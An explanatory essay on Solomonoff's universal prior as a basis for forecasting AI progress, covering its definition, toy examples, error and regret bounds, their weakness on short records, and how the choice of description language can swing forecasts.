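# Universal (Solomonoff) priors as a basis for forecasting AI progress and its effects

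## What a universal prior is, and how an AI forecast would be stated in one

A universal prior is a probability distribution over every hypothesis that can be written as a computer program, with more probability on hypotheses whose programs are shorter. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1960 as a general method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue, now called Solomonoff induction. Its advocates treat it as the ideal that all prediction from data should approach, although no computer can calculate it exactly. The method seems well suited to forecasting AI because the record of AI progress is short and fits many hypotheses about the future. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how probable each hypothesis should have been before anyone looked at the record.

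### The forecaster's problem

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how to revise beliefs when data arrive. For a hypothesis H and data D it reads

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / Σ P(D | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ)

The term P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data. The denominator sums over every hypothesis on the forecaster's list so that the results add up to one. The list and the priors have to come from outside the rule. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011), a long defence of Solomonoff's method, illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. The hypotheses are the possible biases, so the list is easy to draw up, and after enough flips the choice of prior hardly matters.

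In forecasting AI progress, it is hard both to list every hypothesis and to assign prior weights. Suppose the question is when an AI system will be able to carry out a year-long research project unaided. One forecaster lists steady exponential growth, a slowdown as money or data run short, and an acceleration once AI systems do much of the research themselves. A colleague adds an international ban. Bayes' rule provides no way to tell whether the list is complete, and a hypothesis that nobody listed has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. The weights are hard to set because there are no earlier transitions to advanced AI from which to estimate how often each hypothesis came true, and a few years of measurements will not correct a bad initial choice.

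Solomonoff's proposal settles both matters with a single rule. The list contains every program, and the weight of each depends only on its length.

### Programs, lengths and weights

In this setting, a hypothesis is a program that outputs a data sequence or the probabilities of its next items. The program needs a machine to run on. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules. He showed that some machines of this kind are universal, meaning they can imitate any other such machine when given a description of it and its input. A universal machine therefore works much like a general programming language. Once a forecaster has chosen one, every hypothesis has a description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it in that machine's language.

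The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates it with the first ten billion decimal digits of π. Sent digit by digit, they take about forty billion bits, and counting digit frequencies barely shortens the message because the digits look evenly spread. But a program containing a formula for π fits in a few lines. Such sequences are rare because there are few short programs. More than three quarters of all bit strings of a given length have no description that saves more than two bits. A prior that favours short programs therefore puts substantial weight on the data coming from the small, orderly minority.

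The universal prior gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. This is the probability that the first L flips spell out that program when the machine is fed fair coin flips as input. Each extra bit halves the weight, so if one program is ten bits longer than another, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

If any string of bits may count as a program, there are 2^L programs of length L, each with weight 2^−L, so the weights at each length add up to one and the sum over all lengths is infinite. The prior therefore uses only self-delimiting programs, meaning that the machine can tell from the program itself where it ends. No program is then the beginning of another, and by Kraft's inequality the weights add up to at most one.

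With that in place, the prior probability of a record x is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), over the programs p whose output begins with x

The programs in this sum can keep printing after x, as most of the interesting ones do, and their further output is the forecast. The machine reads its input from left to right, prints as it goes and never erases its output. The sum counts only minimal programs, so if the machine has printed x after reading p, the sum does not also count longer inputs that start with p.

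To forecast, one compares the weight of the programs that reproduce the past and then a given next item with the weight of all those that reproduce the past:

M(next | past) = M(past, next) / M(past)

The formula again applies Bayes' rule. A program that prints a definite sequence has likelihood one while its output matches the record and likelihood zero from the first mismatch onwards. The formula therefore excludes every program that has failed to match the record and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

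Some programs print a few bits and then print nothing more, so the probabilities assigned to "next bit 0" and "next bit 1" can add up to slightly less than one. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a semi-measure. To get probabilities that sum to one, a forecaster can divide each by their total, as Solomonoff described.

### Four programs and a three-bit record

Take an imaginary machine with only four programs, and suppose the record so far is 010. The lengths are invented for the illustration.

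| Program | Length | Prior weight | Output | Weight after 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 3 bits | 8/64 | 000000… | 0 |
| Print 1 for ever | 3 bits | 8/64 | 111111… | 0 |
| Repeat 01 for ever | 4 bits | 4/64 | 010101… | 4/64 |
| Print 01, then 0 for ever | 6 bits | 1/64 | 010000… | 1/64 |

The first observed bit, 0, eliminates "print 1 for ever", and the second, 1, eliminates "print 0 for ever". The third, 0, eliminates neither remaining program, because both print 0 there. Their weights sum to 5/64, which is M(010). Dividing each weight by that total gives posterior probabilities of 80 per cent for the alternating program and 20 per cent for the program that settles down to zeros. The alternating program prints 1 as the fourth bit and the other prints 0, so the forecast probability of a 1 is M(0101)/M(010), or 4/64 divided by 5/64, which is 80 per cent.

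Program length determines relative weight only among programs that fit the data. If the fourth bit is 0, the program with the most weight is ruled out, and the six-bit program, which began with less than a twentieth of the total weight, then has all of it.

Description length alone determines the relative weights of the programs that fit the data. The shorter of the two remaining programs is favored four to one because it is two bits shorter. Those odds are the same after three observations as before any, since data that both programs reproduce cannot change the ratio between them. When a forecaster has a short record and many programs fit it, the forecast depends mostly on their description lengths.

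### Noise

A universal prior can handle measurements that do not follow exact rules, such as benchmark scores or adoption figures, because its programs are not limited to printing one definite sequence. They can also use the coin flips that follow them as random input. For example, the toy machine could have a fifth program, five bits long, with the instruction "copy the rest of the input to the output". On random input it prints random bits, so it acts as the hypothesis that the data are fair coin tosses. To print 010 it needs its own five bits and then 010, eight bits in all, for a weight of 1/256. That equals the instruction's weight, 1/32, times the 1/8 probability of getting 010 from three fair coin tosses. The formula for M therefore already includes the Bayesian multiplication of prior by likelihood.

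Including the coin program slightly lowers the forecast that the fourth bit will be 1, from 80 to about 79 per cent. The program matters more if the record grows to 01001. Every rule in the table has then made a mistake and is ruled out, so the coin hypothesis, which never gives any outcome a probability of 1, receives the whole posterior. A noisy hypothesis loses probability when it predicts badly, but a single unexpected outcome does not rule it out.

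A more useful program might, in the same way, compute a growth curve and use further input bits to specify how the measurements scatter around it. The total length is then the length of the rule for the curve plus the number of bits needed to specify the scatter. A more elaborate curve shortens the total if it removes more bits from the scatter than it adds to the rule.

In general one can rewrite M as a mixture, a forecast that averages the forecasts of many hypotheses weighted by their current probabilities:

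M(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x)

Here ν is a probabilistic hypothesis, ν(x) is the probability it gives to the record, and w(ν) is its prior weight. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a mathematical essay posted online, derives this from the fact that the universal machine's input consists of a description of some machine followed by that machine's input. Drawing the whole input at random is equivalent to first drawing a set of probabilistic laws, with a higher chance of drawing laws that can be stated briefly, and then generating a history from them. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026), a philosopher's critical survey, states the general result that sums over random programs and mixtures over probabilistic hypotheses define the same family of priors, provided that the mixture covers every hypothesis whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below.

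### Origins

Ray Solomonoff studied at the University of Chicago under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a logic of induction and, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), hoped to describe the entire universe in one long string of digits. Solomonoff wanted to turn compression into probability, but he repeatedly ran into the problem that any body of data can be compressed to a single bit if the definition is chosen to suit it. In the 1950s he learned about Turing's universal machine from the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, and it gave him a fixed language in which to measure descriptions. His first report, in February 1960, gave a sequence whose shortest description has N binary digits the probability 2^−N. It then observed that longer descriptions of the same sequence should also add to its probability, which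 leads to the sum over descriptions. Two papers in the journal *Information and Control* set out the theory in 1964.

Andrey Kolmogorov, working independently in Moscow, published the same measure of complexity in 1965, and the American mathematician Gregory Chaitin arrived at it soon afterwards. The shortest-description measure is now named after Kolmogorov, and the prior after Solomonoff. Bédard shows that Solomonoff's sum at first diverged because his programs were not self-delimiting. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, gave the prior a rigorous form in 1970 and 1971 by using the machines that print from left to right and never erase, which is why Sterkenburg calls it the Solomonoff-Levin approach.

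### Writing an AI question as a sequence

All of this applies to sequences of symbols, but questions about AI do not come in that form. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this restriction does not limit the method in principle, because one can recast classification, curve fitting and other learning problems as continuing a string. There are two obvious ways to do this for questions about AI.

The simpler way suits a milestone, a defined AI achievement whose date is to be forecast. Fix a starting year, write 0 for every year that ends without the achievement, and write 1 for every year from the achievement on. A milestone still outstanding at the end of 2025, on a record that begins in 2016, gives ten zeros. The forecast for 2026 is then

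M(00000000001) / M(0000000000)

with the correction for silent programs. For a five-year forecast one multiplies together the five yearly probabilities of another 0, each on the assumption that the earlier ones came true, and subtracts the product from one. In this way the prior yields a full distribution over dates.

The forecaster chooses the starting year, and that choice changes the evidence. A record that starts in 1956 has seventy zeros for the same milestone instead of ten. A string of zeros also leaves out nearly everything a forecaster knows, such as how close last year's systems came or how fast spending on computing has grown. The forecaster can interleave such facts with the yearly bits, but a hypothesis then has to predict the whole mixed record, so programs gain or lose weight according to how well they predict spending as well as the milestone.

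The other way is to write down a series of capability measurements. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four systems released a year apart have horizons of 8, 15, 33 and 60 minutes. Take logarithms to base 2, so that one step means one doubling, round to whole numbers, and the series becomes 3, 4, 5, 6. In four-bit blocks it reads

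0011 0100 0101 0110

A short program, "start at 3 and add one each time", prints the sequence so far. Its next output is 0111, which is 7 in binary and stands for 2^7, or 128, minutes. Other programs print the same sequence so far, but then level off or start to climb two steps at a time. The forecast is a weighted average of the predictions of all these programs.

Real AI systems do not appear at even intervals, so a forecaster can use Rathmanner and Hutter's method for curve fitting, which writes each measurement as a date followed by a score. The forecaster then appends the future date of interest and uses the prior to predict the next item. The forecaster can also use the same record for milestone questions. For example, the probability that the horizon will exceed a month of work by 2030 is the total probability of all continuations in which it does.

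The universal prior includes every computable hypothesis about the string, but even small choices the forecaster makes beforehand about encoding can affect which hypotheses fit and limit which forecasts can be stated. Rounding to whole doublings hides the scatter in the invented series, so an exact rule fits. Measurements kept to the minute would need a noisy hypothesis. Four bits can't hold a number above 15, which caps the horizon at 2^15 minutes, or about 546 hours, so no program can express a forecast of a longer horizon by 2030.

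A typical claim in debates about AI, such as "progress will slow down before 2030", is what Rathmanner and Hutter call a partial hypothesis. It describes a set of possible worlds but doesn't fix the probability of any particular record, so it is not yet a hypothesis in the technical sense. An enormous number of programs produce a slowdown, some mild, some abrupt, and some followed by recovery. The prior probability of a slowdown is the combined weight of all these programs, which a forecaster cannot find by measuring the length of the English sentence.

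### The exact prior, bounded priors and loose talk

Forecasting with a universal prior can mean using the exact prior or a bounded one. The exact prior sums over all programs. Nobody can compute it, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell whether they will print anything more. A bounded prior includes only programs below a set length, and usually below a set running time. The toy machine is a very small example. A bounded prior gives definite numbers, and it approaches the exact prior on the same machine as the bounds grow.

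It is debatable how much of the exact prior's justification carries over to a bounded one. Sterkenburg observes that for any computable prediction method, someone could choose a universal machine and a set of bounds under which that method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Saying that a forecast "approximates Solomonoff" therefore means almost nothing until the forecaster specifies the machine, the bounds and, for an AI question, the encoding.

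In the loosest usage, people invoke Solomonoff induction without considering programs. Someone might say, for example, that it favours an exponential because that is the simplest curve through the data. This may be a sensible hunch, but the person hasn't specified a language or counted bits, and has ignored the more complicated programs that would also contribute to the forecast. As Sterkenburg puts it, simplicity is relative to a particular way of measuring descriptions, just as high probability is relative to a particular distribution. He also doubts that simplicity is what matters in these priors, since the same priors can be defined without mentioning program length. A forecaster who appeals to simplicity in this informal way has stated a prior belief and should defend it as one.

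No published AI forecast is known to have been computed from a universal prior, exact or bounded. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff published a forecast of AI's development, but the method Grace Solomonoff describes is a formula for the date, not a sum over programs.

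## What the prior guarantees, and what the guarantee is worth on a short record

The case for forecasting with a universal prior rests mainly on two theorems. The first compares the mixture's forecasts with those of any rival on the same data, and the second compares them with the true probabilities. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) calls a method universally optimal if it passes the first comparison and universally reliable if it passes the second. Both theorems follow from a single inequality, and they cover every computable hypothesis only when the forecaster uses the exact prior.

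### Dominance and regret

None of the terms that make up the mixture M is negative, so their sum is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ w(i) × νᵢ(x), for every hypothesis i and every record x

This property, called dominance, means that the mixture gives any record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that hypothesis i gives it. That fraction is the prior weight of hypothesis i, and it does not shrink as the record grows.

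Turning this into a statement about forecasts requires a score. Log loss penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm, here to base 2, of the probability given to what happened. Giving the actual outcome 50 per cent costs one bit, and giving it 25 per cent costs two. The probabilities of successive items multiply to give the probability of the whole record, so the losses add up to minus the logarithm of that probability. The mixture's regret relative to hypothesis i is its extra total loss:

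regret = −log M(x) + log νᵢ(x) = −log [M(x) / νᵢ(x)] ≤ −log w(i)

If the hypothesis has a program of L bits, its weight is 2^−L and the right-hand side is L. The mixture then loses at most L bits more than that hypothesis on data of any length.

The machine with four programs shows how the losses build up. The table uses the raw weights, without the correction for silent programs.

| Next bit | Probability the mixture gave it | Loss in bits | Total so far |
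|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13/64 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 5/13 | 1.38 | 3.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.68 |
| then 1 | 4/5 | 0.32 | 4.00 |
| or 0 | 1/5 | 2.32 | 6.00 |

If the fourth bit is 1, only the alternating program survives. The mixture has then lost four bits, the length of that program, and loses nothing more as long as the alternation continues. If the fourth bit is 0, its total loss is six bits, the length of the program that settles down to zeros. More than a third of that loss comes at the fourth bit, when the pattern changes.

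The regret bound holds no matter where the data come from. Sterkenburg compares it with an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. Every forecasting method a computer can run corresponds to some hypothesis in the mixture, so if a statistical model does well on AI data, the mixture's total loss exceeds the model's by at most the length of the model's program.

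### Convergence to the true probabilities

The second theorem, which Solomonoff published in 1978, does make an assumption about the source. Suppose a process μ generates the data and some program can calculate the probability μ gives to each next item. Write K(μ) for the length of the shortest such program. For a record of zeros and ones,

Σ E[(M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

The sum covers an infinite sequence of forecasts, and E is the average over the histories that μ could produce. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) adds the errors on both outcomes, which doubles the right-hand side.

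The proof applies dominance to μ. The mixture's total expected log loss exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) × ln 2 in natural-log units. In those units, the expected extra loss at each step is at least twice the expected squared error, so the expected squared errors add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2 / 2. Their infinite sum can be finite only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

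Averaging over histories weakens the guarantee only slightly. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that, for a closely related measure of error, the total has less than a one per cent chance of exceeding its bound by ten.

The assumption that μ is computable is more contentious. Hutter defends it by arguing that a physical system no computer could reproduce would overturn the Church-Turing thesis, the accepted account of what computation can do. Sterkenburg finds the claim that nature is computable hard to evaluate. But Hutter also proves that if the true process is not computable but some computable method predicts it well, the mixture predicts it nearly as well, with extra error set by the length of that method's program. The size of K(μ) is therefore a more serious worry for AI forecasting than whether μ is computable.

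### What a forecaster gains

The prior's main advantage is that it excludes no computable pattern in advance. If the time horizon of AI systems stops growing in 2028, a forecaster who considers only exponential growth of at least 10 per cent a year will keep predicting growth, however many flat years follow. The universal prior includes programs that predict growth followed by a plateau, and programs that predict a jump. The mixture's regret relative to any of these programs never exceeds that program's length, so the mixture eventually learns the new pattern.

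A universal prior also covers hypotheses that someone thinks of only after seeing the data. Ordinary Bayesian practice has no rule for setting the prior of a theory devised to explain a jump that has already happened. Hutter points out that under a universal prior the theory already had a weight, fixed by its length. A theory whose program just includes a copy of the observed jump needs extra bits, so it starts with less weight.

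The mixture learns about a change mostly after it has happened. Chernov and colleagues consider a process that produces l identical items and then switches. At the switch the mixture loses about K(l) bits, which for most values of l is at least log₂ l. After seventy identical years, the loss is roughly six bits or more, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. The mixture is therefore little help to a forecaster whose whole task was to anticipate the switch.

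### Seventy yearly forecasts

Suppose the shortest program for the process behind an AI milestone is only 300 bits long, about the size of 37 characters of plain text. The convergence theorem then limits the total expected squared error to 0.347 × 300, or about 104. A forecast that is wrong by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the bound permits over 400 such forecasts.

A yearly record that begins in 1956, the usual founding date of the field, has about 70 entries. Even if every forecast were wrong by the maximum of 1, the total squared error would be 70, so the bound of 104 rules nothing out for this record. Someone who forecasts 50 per cent every year, without any theory, is never wrong by more than 0.5 and has a total of at most 17.5. The theorem would rule out errors of 0.5 in all 70 years only if the process had a program of about 50 bits or fewer, the length of six characters.

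Hutter's corresponding result for decisions is no more useful here. Suppose each year's decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1. For a 300-bit process, the result allows the square root of the mixture's total expected loss to exceed the square root of the lowest achievable total by up to about 20. The total loss over seventy decisions is at most 70, and the square root of 70 is about 8.4, so the bound rules nothing out.

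A better proof would not strengthen the guarantee much. A yes-or-no observation provides at most one bit of information, as Chernov and colleagues note, so seventy of them cannot identify an arbitrary process that takes 300 bits to describe. Hutter adds that, for most processes, a number of errors proportional to the process's complexity is unavoidable.

The bound is an upper limit on the mixture's loss, and the actual loss may be far lower. The mixture has done well on a milestone record that is still all zeros. If "print 0 for ever" takes ten bits, dominance limits the mixture's total loss over the seventy years to ten bits, an average of a seventh of a bit per year. But a program that prints zeros until 2031 and ones from then on fits the same seventy years perfectly, so the mixture's low loss is no evidence about which of the two programs is right.

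The theorem also limits only the total error, not when errors occur. Hutter acknowledges that after a fixed number of observations it gives "no guarantee on the next instance". Chernov and colleagues attribute this to universality itself. With independent draws from a fixed source, accuracy improves roughly with the square root of the number of draws. But a class that contains every program includes some that behave simply for any chosen number of years and then do something else. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that K(μ) already accounts for such a switch, because a process with a switch needs a longer program. That is correct, but the bound still allows all the permitted error to fall in the few years a forecaster cares about. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* presents the theorem as the key justification for using the method on "long sequences of low complexity", but the milestone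 record is short and its complexity is unknown.

### Adding everything else the forecaster knows

Hutter agrees that forecasts from a short sequence can be arbitrary, but answers that nobody should forecast from seventy bits alone. The forecaster can put all available scientific knowledge in front of the milestone record, or give it to the machine as a second input. With the second input, a hypothesis needs program bits only for what the background knowledge does not contain.

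Chernov and colleagues show how much this can achieve. After a record x of l items, the total expected future error, counted over both outcomes, is at most

ln 2 × (K(μ | x) + K(l)), plus a constant

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for μ when the machine can consult x. Their example is a sequence that repeats one complicated picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The picture takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original theorem allows millions of errors. Once the forecaster has seen one copy, the rest of the description is just an instruction to repeat it, and the bound drops to a small constant.

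This repair helps because a forecaster can't learn 300 bits about AI progress from seventy yearly bits, but might learn them from records of chip production, research spending and benchmark scores. The guarantee then depends on how much remains to be learned, which has to be tiny. Even without K(l) and the constant, which only loosen the bound, it rules out an error of 0.5 in every one of the next ten yearly forecasts only if the background leaves about seven bits or fewer of the process undetermined.

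Nobody can check that condition, because doing so would require knowing μ. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that if the future is very different from the past, the history hardly helps and the bound stays almost as high as at the start. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how closely the future will resemble the past. The extended bound is strong for someone who already expects a close resemblance, but it gives a sceptic no reason to change their mind.

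A more recent version of the reply uses many separate records. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the total excess error over a dataset of sequences is at most the complexity of whatever generated them, so the average excess error per sequence falls towards zero as the dataset grows. With a 300-bit generator and a thousand histories of earlier technologies, the average would be at most 0.3 bits per history. The result requires the histories to be interchangeable, which means treating the history of advanced AI as one more draw from the source that produced the histories of the telephone and the jet engine. People who expect AI systems to speed up their own development would reject that premise. Even if it holds, the forecast for one history could be very bad while the average over a thousand remains low.

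### Whether the theorems justify Occam's razor

Rathmanner and Hutter believe that universal induction provides a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. They start by treating all input strings of the same great length as equally likely. The coin-flip weights that favour shorter programs follow automatically, so the preference for simplicity seems to arise without being assumed.

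Sterkenburg replies that the indifference is itself a choice. Suppose the input comes from a biased coin that lands heads two times in three. A program's weight then depends on how many heads it contains as well as on its length, yet the family of priors across all suitable universal machines is the same as with a fair coin. The proofs also don't use simplicity. Dominance needs only that each hypothesis has a positive weight and that the weights sum to no more than one. In the four-program machine, swapping the weights of "print 0 for ever" and "print 01, then 0 for ever" would improve the regret bound for the longer program from six bits to three and worsen the bound for the shorter from three to six, but both theorems would still hold. Sterkenburg concludes that dominance makes these methods reliable and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

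Hutter partly justifies weighting hypotheses by length. No prior that a short program can compute gives an error bound better than the universal prior's by more than a constant, whatever the process. The constant is roughly the length of the program that computes the rival prior. Over an endless sequence, this makes weighting by length as good as any other rule. With only seventy observations, though, a constant of a few dozen bits can outweigh all the evidence in the data. Which hypotheses count as short also depends on the programming language.

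Sterkenburg has the stronger argument on this narrow point. The convergence bound is small when the true process has a short program, but neither theorem gives reason to think it does. A prior that put most of its weight on an early plateau in AI progress, and a little on everything else, would satisfy the same theorems with different constants. A forecaster who favours continued exponential growth because its program is shorter therefore needs a separate argument that processes like AI progress tend to have short programs in the chosen language.

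## How the choice of description language changes the forecast

A universal prior weights a hypothesis by its length in bits, which depends on the description language. Each universal machine has its own language, and there are infinitely many such machines. With only a few years of AI measurements, the choice of language can determine the forecast. The usual defence is that the choice hardly matters because every universal machine can imitate every other, which is true for an endless record.

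### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V. Since U is universal, there is a program for it that reads any program written for V and does whatever V would have done. Call the length of this translator c bits. Putting the translator in front of V's shortest program for a sequence x gives a program for U that prints x, so U's shortest program for x can be no longer than that:

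K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, for every x

A translator in the other direction, of length c′, gives the same inequality with the machines exchanged. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer translator, however long or complicated x is. This is the invariance theorem. For the priors it takes the form

M_U(x) ≥ 2^−c × M_V(x)

so a forecaster using U loses at most c bits more in total than one using V, on data of any length.

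If the translator between two machines is 1,000 bits long, a forecaster who picks the worse machine loses at most 1,000 bits more than with the better one. Over a million observations, that averages a thousandth of a bit per observation. Over seventy yearly observations, it averages about 14 bits a year, while someone who answers 50 per cent every time loses only one bit a year. Hutter writes that the translator between natural machines is of reasonable size, but he counts 100 as reasonable and perhaps even 2^30, about a billion. With a translator of just 100 bits, the probabilities that two machines assign to the same record can differ by a factor of 10^30.

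### What twenty bits are worth

If one hypothesis about AI is 20 bits longer than another, its prior weight is smaller by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. For the two to end up equally probable, the data must be about a million times more probable under the longer hypothesis.

If one hypothesis is 20 bits longer than another, the time it needs to overcome its lower prior depends on how much their forecasts differ. If the longer hypothesis gave 90 per cent to each year's actual outcome and the shorter one gave 45 per cent, each year would provide one bit of evidence, and the longer hypothesis would catch up in 20 years. If they instead gave 60 and 50 per cent to a yes-or-no event each year, and 60 per cent was correct, the evidence would average about 0.03 bits a year, and catching up would take nearly 700 years.

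Changing the machine can lengthen the description of one hypothesis and shorten that of its rival, so the odds between them can shift by more than the length of one translator. The limit is c + c′, the combined length of the translators in the two directions. If each is 20 bits long, the odds can shift by up to 40 bits, a factor of about a trillion.

### Doubling for ever, or doubling until 2030

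The invented time horizons from earlier, counted in doublings, were 3, 4, 5 and 6. Suppose the last is for 2026. One hypothesis, the endless rule, is "add one every year". Another, the 2030 rule, is "add one every year until 2030, then add nothing".

An ordinary programming language can add, compare and store numbers. Suppose the endless rule takes 30 bits in such a language. The 2030 rule might take 20 bits more, because it also needs the year, a comparison with the year and an instruction to stop rising. Another language could have a single basic instruction for "rise by one a year until 2030, then stay put". If the 2030 rule takes 30 bits in that language, the endless rule takes 50, because it needs the same instruction plus a correction that restarts the rise after 2030.

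| | Ordinary language | Language with the 2030 stop built in |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the endless rule | 30 bits | 50 bits |
| Length of the 2030 rule | 50 bits | 30 bits |
| Odds on the endless rule after the record | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 |
| Probability of another doubling in 2031 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

The lengths are invented, and the last two rows assume that these rules are the only candidates. Both rules print 3, 4, 5, 6, so the record doesn't change the odds between them, and the two forecasters are nearly certain of opposite outcomes despite having identical data. The 2031 observation alone will settle which rule is right, and the forecaster who chose the wrong language will incur a log loss of about 20 bits. This example is consistent with the invariance theorem as long as the translators between the two languages are at least 20 bits long, which is two and a half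 characters of text. Translators between real programming languages are far longer, so they allow larger differences between forecasts.

The ordinary language gives a plateau slightly higher odds than the table shows, because growth could also stop in years other than 2030. If four of the 20 extra bits specify which of sixteen years growth stops in, there are sixteen such rules, and their combined odds relative to the endless rule are 1 to 65,536. Most people who study AI would still give a plateau within sixteen years far higher odds than that.

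Real description languages can favour one forecast over another, even though nobody would build a date like 2030 into them. For example, one modelling package offers exponential growth as a single command and another offers an S-shaped curve. If forecasters compare fitted trend curves by description length, each bit by which one curve is shorter than the other doubles its prior odds.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about ordinary words. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, puts it in terms of simplicity. One hypothesis is that all emeralds are green, and another is that emeralds found until 2020 are green and later ones are blue. The evidence available in 2009 supported both equally, and Occam's razor seems to favour the one without a date. But in a language where "grue" means green until 2020 and blue thereafter, and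 "bleen" means the reverse, the dated hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue", and the other becomes "emeralds are grue until 2020 and bleen afterwards".

The date has since passed and emeralds are still green, which rules out Hutter's version of the hypothesis but not the versions with later dates. The puzzle is that neither vocabulary is simpler in itself, since the basic words of each are complicated to define in the other. Hutter believes that Solomonoff's theory overcomes the problem, though he grants that the arguments have probably not convinced the scientific world. Someone has to choose the machine on which the theory measures simplicity, and the theory favours green over grue if that machine's basic instructions resemble our words.

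The choice of description language is easy for emeralds because nobody expects them to turn blue. But many competent people expect AI progress to slow by some date because electricity, chips or money will run short, and those reasons don't depend on how many symbols it takes to write "until 2030".

### How far two universal priors can differ

Sterkenburg points out that the invariance theorem depends on whether one chooses the machines or the data first. If one chooses two machines first, the difference in complexity per item shrinks to zero as the record grows. But if the record is already fixed when one chooses the machines, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to it "can be literally anything". AI forecasters face the second case, because they already have a record and must still choose a machine.

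For two fixed machines, the theorem guarantees agreement only on average. If two priors differ by a factor of a million on a record of seventy items, they differ by an average factor of 1.22 per item, but the whole disagreement may fall on the item the forecaster cares about. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the predicted continuation becomes independent of the machine as the record grows. For data from a computable random source, both forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two such predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge with each other. Computable substitutes lack even the general guarantee of convergence, which is half of a dilemma Sterkenburg credits to the philosopher Sven Neth.

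It is easy to construct a universal prior that heavily favours one hypothesis. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that one can take any universal mixture, shrink all its weights by a common factor, give the freed weight to a single chosen hypothesis, and still have a universal mixture. A prior that puts 99.9999 per cent on the 2030 rule and spreads the remaining millionth over every program in the usual way is therefore universal. Its regret bounds relative to the other hypotheses are 20 bits worse, a fixed amount that becomes negligible as the record grows without limit.

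Leike and Hutter's most drastic examples concern AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions. They construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives nearly all its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy but gives it no further reward once it deviates. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects a tolerable reward from doing so, so it never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards. Leike and Hutter stress that prediction is safer, since changing the universal Turing machine that defines the prior changes the number of errors only by a constant. A forecaster will see what happens in 2031 whatever the forecast was, but a government that bans a type of AI system because of a forecast is closer to the agent's position, because it won't observe what the system would have done.

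Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions adapts easily to forecasting. In the adapted version, a machine reads seventy input bits, runs the rest of its input as an ordinary program, and flips the program's nth output bit whenever the nth of the seventy is a 1. The machine is universal, since putting seventy zeros in front of any program leaves its output unchanged. But the seventy bits are random, so every seventy-year record gets the same probability. With the correction for silent programs, the forecast for each of those years is 50 per cent, whatever has happened so far. Leike and Hutter call their own version unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the period that matters. They also note that in such cases the error bound for prediction doesn't guarantee even one correct forecast within the period.

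### Natural machines

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that any string, however complicated, has complexity 1 on some universal machine. They regard this as a "philosophical nuisance" confined to contrived examples, because the machine's designer would have to know the string already and store it in the hardware. They compare such a machine to a programming language in which the command "print j" outputs some enormous number. The command is short, but the processor instructions it compiles to contain the whole number.

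One possible test is to count a machine as natural if an agreed reference machine can run its programs with the help of a short translator. A machine with a long string built in fails, because its translator has to contain the string. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that there is no agreed reference machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. In his list of open problems, Hutter calls formally identifying natural machines the most important one in universal induction and probably the hardest.

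Even with an agreed reference machine, the test would be too coarse for AI forecasting, where disagreements depend on small biases. Rathmanner and Hutter's argument deals with absurd biases, and the test does catch a machine that stores a million-digit number. But a test that passes translators of 100 bits would miss a built-in stop in 2030, which adds perhaps 20 bits. The seventy-bit scrambler might well pass too, because "read seventy bits and flip the output accordingly" is a short instruction.

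### The machine as a place to put knowledge

Solomonoff, who invented the method, saw value in its dependence on the machine. *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* lists subjectivity, along with completeness, among the properties of the universal distribution. It also summarises a 2003 report in which he argued that good predictions usually need a different universal distribution for each problem domain. On this view, forecasters put in what they already know by choosing the machine. Someone who has studied how technologies mature can use a language in which levelling off has a short description.

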